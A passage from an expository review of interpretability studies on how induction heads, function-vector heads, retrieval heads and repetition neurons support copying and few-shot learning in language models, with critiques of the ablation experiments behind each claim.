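Crosbie and Shutova also tested whether the induction pattern itself caused these losses. They first looked at what the top five heads in Llama-3-8B attended to during the word-pair tasks. At the final colon, where the model must give its answer, the highest-scoring head attended mostly to earlier labels, especially the correct one. At the end of "grape", it attended to words that had followed other fruits.

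They then blocked this pattern. In the word tasks, the block covered tokens that had followed others of the same category, including the labels after earlier colons. In the letter tasks, which have no such categories, it applied only to labels, colons and line breaks.

In Llama-3-8B, blocking the pattern in 1% of heads cut accuracy on alternating letters from 91.3% to 65.3%, while removing the heads entirely cut it to 59.7%. With 3% of heads, blocking cut accuracy on fruit and animal pairs to 82.2%, while full removal cut it to 69.4%. Blocking the pattern alone therefore caused most of the accuracy loss seen with full removal in the first case, and over half in the second. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern in 3% of heads reduced accuracy on alternating letters to 61.2%, lower than the 72.5% after full removal.

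This is good evidence that the heads' attention to earlier labels and matching words matters, but Crosbie and Shutova did not report a random control for the blocking test. Blocking the same heads from attending to an equal number of other positions would show how much harm comes from interfering with attention in general. The test also covered only the letter and word tasks, so it doesn't establish why accuracy fell on tasks such as SUBJ.

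### Finding facts in long texts

In practice, models often copy text to answer a question, such as when a user asks for a date in a contract. The current token may not appear earlier in the text, so the model has to find the relevant passage by its meaning. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified attention heads that do this and called them retrieval heads.

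Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a long, unrelated text contains one sentence that answers a question. As the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token when the token it attends to most is in that sentence and is also the token the model produces. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and counted those with a score of at least 0.1 as retrieval heads, which were about 3% to 6% of all heads.

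Unlike the prefix-matching score, the retrieval score measures heads while the model copies real text. Retrieval heads and induction heads both move earlier tokens into the output, but Wu and colleagues did not measure how many heads belong to both groups, so we can't infer from their results exactly how removing the top induction heads would affect retrieval. The results do show that retrieval could suffer if an intervention against repetition also affects heads that copy from long texts.

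Removing the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100. Removing the same number of random heads did much less harm. When only the strongest heads were missing, the models tended to give part of the answer. One needle sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, and a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With more heads missing, the models began to give made-up answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. These answers are fluent, so perplexity and loop counts could both fail to detect the problem.

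Wu and colleagues next tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on questions about recent news articles, which the model could not have memorised. They scored the answers with F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. Removing retrieval heads reduced F1 by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another, while removing random heads made no significant difference.

Removing retrieval heads also impaired reasoning. The tests used exam questions, school maths problems and questions that require several facts. Removing the heads had little effect when the model answered immediately, but performance fell substantially when it wrote out its reasoning first, often because it overlooked information in the question. Written reasoning has to refer back to the question and to earlier steps, so it depends on copying even when the final answer does not appear in the prompt. Short-answer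 benchmarks are therefore a poor way to check whether a reasoning model has lost some of its copying ability.

Later work has used the damage from masking these heads as a training signal. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) generated answers from an intact model and from a copy without its retrieval heads, then trained the model to prefer the intact model's answers. They note that Huang and colleagues had used retrieval-head masking in 2025 to make long answers more faithful to their source text.

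The training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on long-text tasks with 128,000-token inputs from 46.4 to 48.7. The score rose only to 47.2 when the worse answers came from a model with the same number of randomly chosen non-retrieval heads removed instead. The largest relative gains were in writing answers with citations (3.1 to 5.3) and ranking passages by relevance (13.7 to 18.2), which both require the model to refer back to particular documents. The score for learning from many examples rose only from 83.8 to 84.9, although it had less room to improve.

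This evidence is indirect, because Ma and Okazaki report scores for the retrained models, not for the models with heads removed. Gains in Qwen3-8B were smaller, and at 128,000 tokens a control that removed heads at random did slightly better than their method. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to retrieval being spread over more heads in Qwen3-8B, so the remaining heads can make up for the missing ones. If they are right, removing a fixed share of copying heads will harm some models much more than others.

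### Does all few-shot learning depend on induction heads?

Good evidence shows that removing induction heads harms pattern matching in large models, since the performance of two quite different models fell far more than when random heads were removed. The direct evidence that it harms exact copying comes mainly from small models, with support from retrieval heads in larger ones. These findings do not establish the broader claim that all few-shot learning depends on induction heads, and some of Crosbie and Shutova's results count against it.

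Removing Llama-3-8B's top induction heads did not reduce how much it gained from examples on ETHOS. With 3% of its heads removed, InternLM2-20B could still label film reviews as "Foo" or "Bar" with 92.3% accuracy, down from 94.1%. It could only have learned what those labels meant from the prompt. Either the lower-scoring induction heads were enough for this task, or the model had another way to learn it. It may have used function-vector heads, which output a summary of the task instead of a particular token to copy.

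The tasks cover a narrow range. In all of them, the model chooses from two or four labels, so it helps to look up the labels of similar examples. Crosbie and Shutova did not test other uses of few-shot prompts, such as showing a model how to translate a sentence or rewrite text in a certain style.

Copying is also difficult to separate from a head's other work. Olsson and colleagues found a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that had a prefix-matching score of 0.94 and also helped sort phrases such as "June grape" and "purple frog" into categories. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention from the colon before each label went to earlier examples of the right category. Another head, with a score of 0.85, helped translate between English, French and German. Removing either head would remove both its literal copying and its more abstract work. A drop in few-shot accuracy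 therefore doesn't show that the model needed word-for-word copying to learn from its examples.

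## Which kinds of in-context learning survive without copying heads?

A language model that loses many of its induction heads can often still learn from examples when the answer is a word not already in the prompt, such as a translation or an opposite. It loses much more of its ability to reproduce text exactly, and it can also get worse at tasks where the answer is one of the labels in the prompt. These results count against Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Much of few-shot learning seems to depend on other attention heads, which carry information about the task the examples show.

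### Function-vector heads

A few-shot prompt about opposites might read "hot: cold, tall: short, early: late, big:". The answer, "small", appears nowhere in the prompt, so no head can supply it by copying. The model has to infer the task from the examples and apply it to "big". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li et al., 2023) found that a small number of function-vector heads carry a summary of the task to the end of the prompt.

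To find them, the researchers ran a model on many correct prompts for one task and averaged each head's output at the final token. Because the prompts asked about different words, the average mostly reflects the task they shared. Next, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples, as in "hot: late, tall: cold, early: short, big:", so that they no longer showed the task. They ran the model on these shuffled prompts, replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

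Suppose the model gives "small" a probability of 0.05 after the shuffled examples, and 0.20 when one head's output is replaced with its average output on the correct prompts. The head's score on this prompt is the increase, 0.15. Its function-vector score is the average of these increases over many prompts and tasks.

Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They summed these heads' average outputs for a task to get its function vector. When they added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, GPT-J could often do the task without any examples. Its average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and English-to-French translation, rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the models answered correctly when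 given ten examples.

The vector had much less effect in late layers, which suggests that it triggers further processing instead of supplying the answer directly.

At the end of a few-shot prompt, function-vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would. However, some of them do not show this pattern on other texts with repeated tokens.

### Removing one type of head and keeping the other

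Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on prefix matching, and a function-vector score. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by induction score did not overlap with the top 2% by function-vector score. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%.

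A head's induction score and function-vector score are still related. In most models, the top function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads, and the top induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. Removing a model's top induction heads can therefore also remove some of its information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt removed 1% to 20% of heads by mean ablation, then measured accuracy with ten examples on 19 tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, translating English into German and naming the country a park is in. When they chose heads by one score alone, removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, followed by induction heads and then random heads.

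They then repeated the experiment, keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy. The gap between the two types was wider in larger models, and in the 70-million-parameter model they mattered about equally.

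This is good evidence that few-shot learning in larger models depends more on function-vector heads. Copying may still contribute, because the exclusion leaves intact the heads that score highly on both measures, and those heads may contribute partly by copying.

Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablations, so losing these heads may account for some of the damage they found. Their test of blocking the induction pattern doesn't rule this out, because function-vector heads also get much of their information from earlier labels. Their tasks also differed. Recognising a letter pattern labelled "Foo" depends entirely on the prompt, whereas a model may already have learned which country a park is in and need the examples only to identify the question. Induction heads could therefore matter much more for the letter patterns than for the parks.

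### Why token loss points to induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much loss falls between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, the measure Olsson and colleagues used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, the results reversed, and removing induction heads reduced this fall more than removing function-vector heads. The difference was smaller in larger models. Some of the disagreement about induction heads therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to refer to two different measurements.

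Kapl, Maile and colleagues found the same split in three models built differently but trained on the same 100 billion tokens (*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, October 2026). A standard model had 36 layers throughout training. A grown model started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them. A looped model applied one block of layers twice for every token, a design feature unrelated to repetitive output.

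Kapl and colleagues used 19 tasks and the same exclusions as Yin and Steinhardt. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads reduced the fall in loss more.

In tests that removed 9% of heads, removing function-vector heads made predictions worse early in the text, and the damage then stayed roughly level. Removing induction heads did increasing damage as the text went on, probably because a longer text offers more to copy. Equal damage at the 50th and 500th tokens leaves the difference in loss between them unchanged, so a measure based on that difference misses much of the harm from removing function-vector heads.

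The grown and looped models also relied more on induction heads. Removing larger shares of these heads reduced both few-shot performance and the fall in loss more than it did in the standard model. In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so chance may explain some of the difference.

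### Copying words and copying meanings

To translate "waxwing", a model has to retrieve the word's meaning from the prompt rather than its exact tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that token induction heads copy the next token, while separate concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word or name.

The researchers distinguished token heads from concept heads by testing how many tokens ahead a head's output affects predictions. The word "waxwing" might consist of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the model repeats the word, a token head raises the probability of "w". A concept head carries information about the whole word, so its output at that point also makes "ax" more probable one step later. To find concept heads, the researchers took each head's output from a prompt that contained the word, inserted it into a prompt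 without the word, and measured the change in the probability of the second token. To find token heads, they used random tokens and measured the change for the first one. Few heads scored near the top on both tests.

Feucht and colleagues then gave models a list of ten words, followed by the start of a matching second list. Depending on the task, the second list repeated the words or gave their English translations, synonyms or opposites. In another version, both lists consisted of the same random tokens.

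Removing token heads from Llama-2-7B stopped it from copying random tokens, but it could still translate and give synonyms and opposites. Removing concept heads had the reverse effect. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, presumably because it can reproduce a familiar word from its tokens or from its meaning. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but removing token heads had less clear-cut effects in Pythia-6.9B. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, so token heads may help to translate them.

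The researchers also asked models to copy whole passages after removing 32 token heads, about 3% of the total. Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence about a writer's comments on some poetry, leaving out the phrase "not without pleasure" and moving "a kind of opalescent light" to the end. Llama-3-8B was given four lines of Python that collect every second item in a list, but it rewrote them more compactly.

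These are individual examples, and the researchers chose to remove 32 heads because that number caused paraphrasing without stopping copying altogether. Still, the examples show damage that would be easy to miss, because a paraphrase can have normal perplexity and keep the original meaning. In a quotation or a contract, it is a serious error. Removing token heads might also fail to stop loops in which a reasoning model keeps returning to the same idea in different words.

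Translation needs function-vector heads as well as concept heads. In one experiment, the researchers recorded the outputs of concept heads as Llama-2-7B translated "child" from Spanish into Italian, then inserted them as it translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese for "child". When they transferred function-vector heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model kept the German word's meaning but answered in English. So concept heads mainly affect which meaning the model expresses, and function-vector heads affect what it does with that meaning. The division isn't complete, since in each of the two Llama models one head had the highest score both as a concept head and as a function-vector head.

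### Training a model without rewarding copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether few-shot learning can develop when a model has little reason to learn to copy. Their method, Hapax, changes which predictions count during training. If a text has already contained "Mrs Dursley" and the same two tokens appear again, the model still reads them, but its prediction of the second "Dursley" doesn't affect its weights. This rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

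The researchers trained two billion-parameter models on the same text, one in this way and one without exclusions. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, compared with only one in the Hapax model. The Hapax model was also 66% less accurate at repeating random tokens. The smaller number of counted predictions doesn't explain the difference. Early in training, a model with the same number of exclusions at random positions copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for Hapax.

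Şahin and colleagues then gave the models five examples of each of 34 tasks whose answers are not words from the question. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so a model can do fairly well by repeating an answer from the examples. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which none of the examples had the same answer as the question. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes one additional task that does require copying.

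| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax model | Ordinary model, answer not in examples | Hapax model, answer not in examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Present to past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Translation into English (average of eight languages) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 64.6 | 17.4 | 2.7 | 36.8 |
| Topic of a news story | 32.7 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
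| Average of all 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Copying the first of three words | 94.9 | 19.1 | – | – |

The Hapax model did at least as well as the ordinary model on most tasks that require a new word. Both models were poor at translation, so their scores on it are weak evidence about whether good translation would survive. The Hapax model still developed function-vector heads and concept heads, and its few-shot performance still depended on the function-vector heads.

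Classification suffered badly in the standard test. The Hapax model's accuracy on sentiment was 17.4%, while choosing between the two labels at random would give about 50%. Its results look much better when the answer is missing from the examples, but with only two labels, that test favors a model that avoids repetition. If the right answer is "positive", all five examples must be labeled "negative", and a model that tends to copy will repeat that label.

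Hapax training probably encourages the model to avoid repetition. After a second "Mrs", the prediction counts toward the loss only if the next token has not followed "Mrs" before, so the model can reduce its loss by making "Dursley" less probable there. Consistent with this, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the Hapax model lowered the probability of the token that would continue the repeat, compared with two in the ordinary model. The higher average of 22.1% therefore doesn't show that Hapax models learn better from examples. In normal use, a prompt usually includes examples of every label, so the standard test is a better guide to how Hapax training affects classification.

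Hapax also made ordinary prediction much worse. After 5,000 training steps, its loss on new text was 3.76 (a perplexity of about 43), compared with 2.67 (about 14) for the ordinary model. Random exclusions gave a loss of 2.70, so nearly all of the increase came from excluding repeated text.

A stricter version also excluded near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a space before it. It copied even worse, and its average on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9% in the standard test, although its translation score rose to 7.9%. This version excluded more than half of the training tokens, so the overall decline may come from the loss of other useful training as well as the loss of copying.

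The main comparison used one training run of each kind. Two more pairs of runs and a comparison of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

### Giving a model extra practice at copying

Sabry and Belz did roughly the opposite of Hapax by adding copying exercises to some models' training text. Each exercise had 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens, in either the original or the reverse order. The exercises were frequent at the start of training and gradually disappeared. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation, so the exercises replaced some natural text.

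In the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text, removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer reduced accuracy on 19 simple few-shot tasks by 19.5% of its original value, while removing random heads reduced it by 4.0%. In models trained with copying exercises, removing the top induction heads reduced accuracy by only 8.7% to 14.5%.

Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises spread copying over more heads, so that others can take over when the top ones are missing. Their evidence is mixed. At this size, 12 of the top heads they tracked had a positive induction score in the natural-text model, but only six did in the model trained on forward copying. Perplexity on natural text was also worse with the exercises (14.9) than without them (14.1). Whatever the explanation, how much a model loses when its top induction heads are removed depends partly on its training.

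### Moving copying into a separate module

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave models a dedicated module for copying. The usual output layer still computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The new module assigns probabilities to positions in the earlier text, and each position contributes its probability to the token found there. The model then mixes the two predictions:

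p(token) = (1 − λ) × p_vocabulary(token) + λ × p_copy(token)

The model sets λ separately for each prediction. For example, the copying module might give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to two places where "Dursley" appears, for a total of 0.9. If the usual output layer gives "Dursley" a probability of 0.2 and λ is 0.5, the final probability is 0.55.

Godey and Artzi trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without a copying module. They tested copying with a random sequence shown twice and counted as induction heads those with an induction score above 0.3. On sequences totaling 128 tokens, the standard models had 13 to 15 induction heads, while the models with the module had four. The models with the module also copied better. At 2,048 tokens, a standard model did worse than if it had treated every token as equally likely, while the corresponding model with the module copied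 almost perfectly.

The same model also scored higher on the few-shot part of a long-text benchmark (28.3 compared with 20.7). Better copying may not explain this gain, because the module also improved predictions of tokens that the model did not copy. Godey and Artzi found that most of the benefit disappeared when they blocked the module's training signal from reaching the rest of the model.

A model with few induction heads may therefore still copy well. A separate module might also make copying easier to control, since lowering λ would weaken it without changing any attention heads. But this might not stop loops, because the remaining induction heads could still repeat text through the usual output layer.

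### Never having copying heads and losing them later

The Hapax results come from training in which copying earns little reward from the start, so they don't show that researchers could remove induction heads from an existing model and keep most of its few-shot learning. In Hapax training, every part of the model develops under that condition, and other heads can take on work that induction heads might have done. In a finished model, later layers have developed to use the induction heads' output, and removing the heads takes that output away without giving the other layers a chance to adjust.

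Researchers also can't safely conclude that an ability requires induction heads just because it disappears when those heads are removed. The finished model relied on them, but a differently trained model might have the same ability without them.

Yin and Steinhardt also speculated that induction heads help function-vector heads form during training. They found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out with high induction scores, but no head changed in the other direction. Function-vector heads still formed in Hapax, which suggests that a model doesn't need many strong induction heads to develop them. However, some weak prefix matching remained and may have helped.

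For a fix applied to an existing model, ablations are the more relevant evidence. The table compares them with the Hapax results.

| Ability | Removing heads from a finished model | Training with Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | Severe harm to copying random tokens when Feucht and colleagues removed token heads, but ordinary words survived | Severe harm: accuracy on random tokens fell by 66% |
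| Pattern completion | Severe harm: Llama-3-8B fell to chance on letter patterns when Crosbie and Shutova removed 3% of heads | No direct test of letter patterns |
| Translation by example | Little harm from removing token heads, but clear harm from removing concept heads or function-vector heads | No loss on average, but both models scored very low |
| Classification by example | Often little harm with familiar labels, but large losses on some tasks with meaningless labels in Crosbie and Shutova's tests | Severe harm in the standard test: sentiment accuracy fell from 64.6% to 17.4% |

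## What is lost when repetition neurons are silenced?

In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing 250 repetition neurons in the last layers removes much of the model's ability to recognise patterns from examples. Silencing 250 in the middle layers barely affects that ability and still stops some loops, so researchers have proposed it as a way to reduce repetition. The experiments behind the proposal tested classification and translation, but not exact copying.

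### Turning the neurons off and on

Hiraoka and Inui studied four models with about two to three billion parameters: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and the Japanese model LLM-jp-3-1.8B. They suggested that repetition neurons in the middle layers detect repetition, and that the larger group in the last layer makes the model copy.

To test whether the neurons cause loops, the researchers collected 100 new looping texts from each model and generated them again, setting the repetition neurons to zero from the token where each loop had begun. The number of looping texts fell by up to 25%, more than when they silenced random neurons. In Gemma-2B it fell by up to 35% with better settings for selecting the neurons, such as comparing 10 or 15 tokens on each side of the start of the loop instead of 30.

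Hiraoka and Inui conclude that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. But their experiment measured how often silencing these neurons stops a loop, which isn't quite the same as how much of the problem they cause. Other components may keep a loop going without them, and a disturbance unrelated to repetition can also end a loop by changing what the model generates.

In one example, Gemma-2B wrote a list of short questions about a home that ended "The garage? The driveway?" and then repeated "The driveway?" until it reached the length limit. With 600 repetition neurons silenced, it stopped the list after the first "The driveway?" and wrote ordinary sentences. The researchers suggest that some of the neurons copy the template "The ...?" while others copy the word "driveway". Users often want the model to continue a template, so silencing the neurons that copy it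 could do harm.

They also tried the reverse, adding 1.0 to the neurons' activations from the 51st token of texts that did not loop. This caused more loops than activating random neurons did, although random neurons also caused many. The researchers think unstable internal states can also lead to loops. In a text about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished its sentence, then copied sentences it had written before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to encourage copying from the context, which is a reason to check whether silencing them harms useful copying.

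Hiraoka and Inui measured general damage only by perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which rose moderately when they silenced repetition neurons and less when they silenced random ones. They did not test useful copying or few-shot learning. They call the damage acceptable because GPT-2, a much older model, had a perplexity of 18.34 on the same text. The increase over the model's own original score matters more, because a model can become much worse than it was and still be better than GPT-2.

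The Japanese model's perplexity on the English articles rose much more than that of the other models. The researchers suggest that neurons linked to repetition in Japanese have other functions in English. If so, silencing neurons chosen from loops in one language could harm a model's performance in another.

The effect of silencing may also depend on model size. In Gemma-7B, the repetition neurons lay mainly in the last layer, and silencing them stopped fewer loops than in Gemma-2B. Activating them still caused many loops, so the effect of activating a neuron is a poor guide to how much silencing it will help.

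### Pattern recognition after silencing

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested how much silencing repetition neurons impairs few-shot learning. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B.

They rebuilt the five two-label tasks of Crosbie and Shutova, in which a model labels letter sequences or word pairs "Foo" if they follow a pattern and "Bar" if they don't. Each letter task had 1,000 sequences and each word task had 500 pairs, and half the examples in each task followed the pattern. They also changed the unpatterned word pairs. In the original fruit and animal task, every unpatterned pair was a piece of furniture and a profession, which is itself a pattern. The new version drew these pairs from four combinations, such as a vegetable and a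 vehicle or a body part and an instrument.

Doan and colleagues ranked neurons by the same difference in activation before and after a loop begins. They then zeroed up to 250 neurons in the first, middle or last fifth of the model's layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, so 250 is about 0.05% of them. In a separate test, they removed the 31 attention heads (3%) with the highest prefix-matching scores.

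The table shows how recall on patterned inputs changed, in percentage points, with ten examples in the prompt.

| Task | 250 early neurons | 250 middle neurons | 250 late neurons | 3% of induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | −0.7 | −3.8 | −43.4 | −76.7 |
| Repeated final letter | −0.6 | −2.2 | −55.9 | −77.1 |
| Mirrored letters | +0.5 | −7.0 | −68.0 | −75.4 |
| Fruit and animal | −1.0 | −1.5 | −38.0 | −53.1 |
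| Vegetable and vehicle | −1.7 | −5.2 | −59.3 | −63.2 |

The order was the same with five examples. Silencing the middle neurons lowered patterned recall by at most 5 points, silencing the late neurons lowered it by 36 to 65 points, and removing the induction heads lowered it by 42 to 72 points.

General damage doesn't explain the large losses. Removing 3% of heads at random lowered patterned recall by at most 5.1 points with ten examples. Removing random heads while also silencing random neurons left recall almost unchanged.

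A late neuron has few layers after it, so its output reaches the logits almost directly and later layers can do little to compensate when it is silenced. Doan and colleagues suggest that later layers compensate for silenced middle neurons. They also point out that worked examples are already full of repeated patterns, so the model may need early detectors less.

### Why recall on unpatterned inputs rises

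Recall fell on patterned inputs and rose on unpatterned ones. Each task has equal numbers of both kinds of input, so the change in accuracy is the average of the two changes in recall. The table gives these changes in percentage points, again with ten examples.

| Task | Late neurons: unpatterned recall | Late neurons: accuracy | 3% of heads: unpatterned recall | 3% of heads: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
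| Alternating letters | +21.8 | −11 | +14.5 | −31 |
| Repeated final letter | +24.7 | −16 | +18.7 | −29 |
| Mirrored letters | +42.6 | −13 | +37.9 | −19 |
| Fruit and animal | +4.7 | −17 | +3.2 | −25 |
| Vegetable and vehicle | +21.3 | −19 | +18.3 | −22 |

The rise comes from a bias towards "Bar", which makes the model report fewer false patterns but miss more real ones.

Silencing repetition neurons makes the model less biased towards finding repetition, as Doan and colleagues write, but it doesn't follow that the model gets better at telling which inputs have no pattern. A model that answered "Bar" every time would have perfect recall on unpatterned inputs without being able to tell them from patterned ones. The fall in accuracy shows that the new bias added more errors than it removed.

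Silencing the middle neurons changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points on every task. On mirrored letters, for instance, patterned recall fell by 7.0 points and unpatterned recall rose by 6.6. The small losses in the first table therefore come mostly from a slight shift towards "Bar", and the model still seems able to separate patterned from unpatterned inputs.

The late neurons might also affect the choice of label more than the recognition of patterns. Researchers could check this by comparing the logits of "Foo" and "Bar" for each input. If the "Foo" logit still tended to be higher relative to "Bar" for patterned inputs than for unpatterned ones, adding a constant to it would restore much of the accuracy. The model would still recognise the patterns but would need stronger evidence to answer "Foo".

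Swapping the labels would also help, because "Foo" marks the pattern in every sample prompt. Doan and colleagues aimed for an even mix of labels, but one sample prompt has seven examples labelled "Foo" and three labelled "Bar". In such a prompt, a neuron that just promoted the more frequent label would look like a pattern detector.

### How many heads does it take?

Doan and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how many induction heads they had to remove before pattern recognition collapsed. In the main text, they write that removing three or more heads was enough, and they describe the accompanying graph as covering one to ten heads. But the losses they quote match their results for removing 3% of heads, or 31, and their conclusion also places the collapse at 3%. In their detailed results, removing 1% of heads, or ten, changed patterned recall by between −2.5 and +5.2 points with ten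 examples. The accounts would agree if "three heads" and "ten heads" in the text meant 3% and 10%.

Removing 1% of heads had a modest effect only on patterned inputs, though the conclusion describes the effect as modest without that limit. On unpatterned inputs, recall fell by 19 to 47 points, so accuracy fell by 10 to 23 points. Silencing the late neurons caused a similar drop. Crosbie and Shutova likewise found large losses on letter patterns after removing 1% of the heads in Llama-3-8B.

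Removing ten heads made the model detect patterns that weren't there, while removing 31 made it miss real ones. A test that used only patterned inputs would not have revealed any of the damage from the smaller removal.

### Do the heads work through the neurons?

Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate late repetition neurons, which make the model repeat. As evidence, they removed 3% of the heads and silenced 250 late neurons at once. Patterned recall fell by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks, and by up to 96 points in some settings. The other two models also lost the most on patterned inputs when both groups were missing.

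A larger loss from the joint intervention is weak evidence for a cascade. If the heads affected the answer only by activating these 250 neurons, removing the heads would do no further harm once the neurons were silenced. Removing the heads alone also could not do more damage than silencing the neurons alone, but it did in all five tasks. On alternating letters, for example, the loss was 76.7 points from removing the heads and 43.4 from silencing the neurons. The heads must therefore also influence the answer in other ways, perhaps through neurons outside the 250.

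A simpler explanation is that the heads and neurons contribute by partly separate routes, and the losses from disabling each add up. Suppose an intact model has a patterned recall of 0.96, silencing the neurons alone removes 0.48, and removing the heads alone removes 0.72. The two losses total 1.20, which is more than the intact model's recall, so doing both would lower recall by 96 points, to about zero, without any cascade.

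The joint experiment can't separate these explanations, because the interventions were too strong. In four of the five tasks, the two separate losses add up to more than 100 points, so recall would fall close to zero whether the heads and neurons worked independently or were partly connected. Weaker interventions that each lowered recall by 10 or 20 points would make it possible to see how the losses combine.

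A better test would remove the heads and check whether the late neurons become less active on patterned inputs. Researchers could then restore the neurons to their usual activations, with the heads still removed. If recall recovered, the neurons would be passing on what the heads had detected. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the neurons' role rests only on ablation and needs this kind of tracing.

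The layer positions of induction heads and repetition neurons show only that a cascade from the heads to the neurons is possible, because components can be in the right order without being connected. In Gemma-2B, Hiraoka and Inui found the most induction heads in layer 14 of 18 and the most repetition neurons in layer 18, the order a cascade would require. In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, the layers with many induction heads did not closely match those with many repetition neurons. Some early groups of repetition neurons instead shared a layer with heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token rather than to the token after each copy.

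### Effects on loops

To measure the benefit of silencing repetition neurons, Doan and colleagues took 100 texts in which the model had looped and silenced the neurons from the start of each loop. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B alongside the loss in patterned recall with ten examples.

| Intervention | Effect on loops | Change in patterned recall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Early neurons | Negligible | −1.7 to +0.5 |
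| Middle neurons | Fewer loops, shown on a graph with no figure in the text | −7.0 to −1.5 |
| Late neurons | Up to 40% fewer loops | −68.0 to −38.0 |
| 3% of induction heads | A sharp drop, with no figure in the text | −77.1 to −53.1 |
| 3% of random heads | Some reduction from removing random heads | −5.1 to −0.2 |

Silencing the late neurons left at least 60% of the loops in place and greatly reduced in-context learning. Doan and colleagues call this trade-off counterproductive.

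The result for random heads shows how easily a loop can break. Every text in the test had already looped under greedy decoding, so changing the model could only reduce the number of loops or leave it the same. The test can't detect new loops that an intervention causes in text that would not otherwise have looped. A fair estimate of the benefit would subtract the result for random heads and include prompts on which the intact model does not loop.

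Removing more than 3% of the induction heads brought some of the loops back. Doan and colleagues take this as a sign that only a small group of heads is responsible for loops. That would explain why removing more heads stops reducing loops, but not why it increases them. General damage to the model seems a better explanation, since removing many heads from this model produced broken output, and activating random neurons also led to loops in the earlier work. If so, a stronger intervention can cause more loops and also reduce in-context learning further.

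The comparison between harm and benefit is also weak because the tests silenced the neurons at different times. In the loop test, every neuron was working while the model read its prompt and wrote the first part of its text, but in the classification tests, the neurons were already silent when the model read the examples. The loss in few-shot learning might be smaller if silencing began only after a loop had started. Silencing the neurons all the time might also change how many loops occur.

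### Film reviews and translation

Doan and colleagues next checked whether silencing harms two more ordinary tasks. In the first, the models labelled 1,000 film reviews from SST-2 as positive or negative. The researchers scored the labels with F1, which here runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and mistaken labels.

| Model and prompt | Intact | Middle neurons silenced | Late neurons silenced |
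|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no examples | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five examples | 0.889 | 0.896 | 0.857 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no examples | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, five examples | 0.935 | 0.937 | 0.932 |
| Llama-2-13B, no examples | 0.810 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
| Llama-2-13B, five examples | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.937 |

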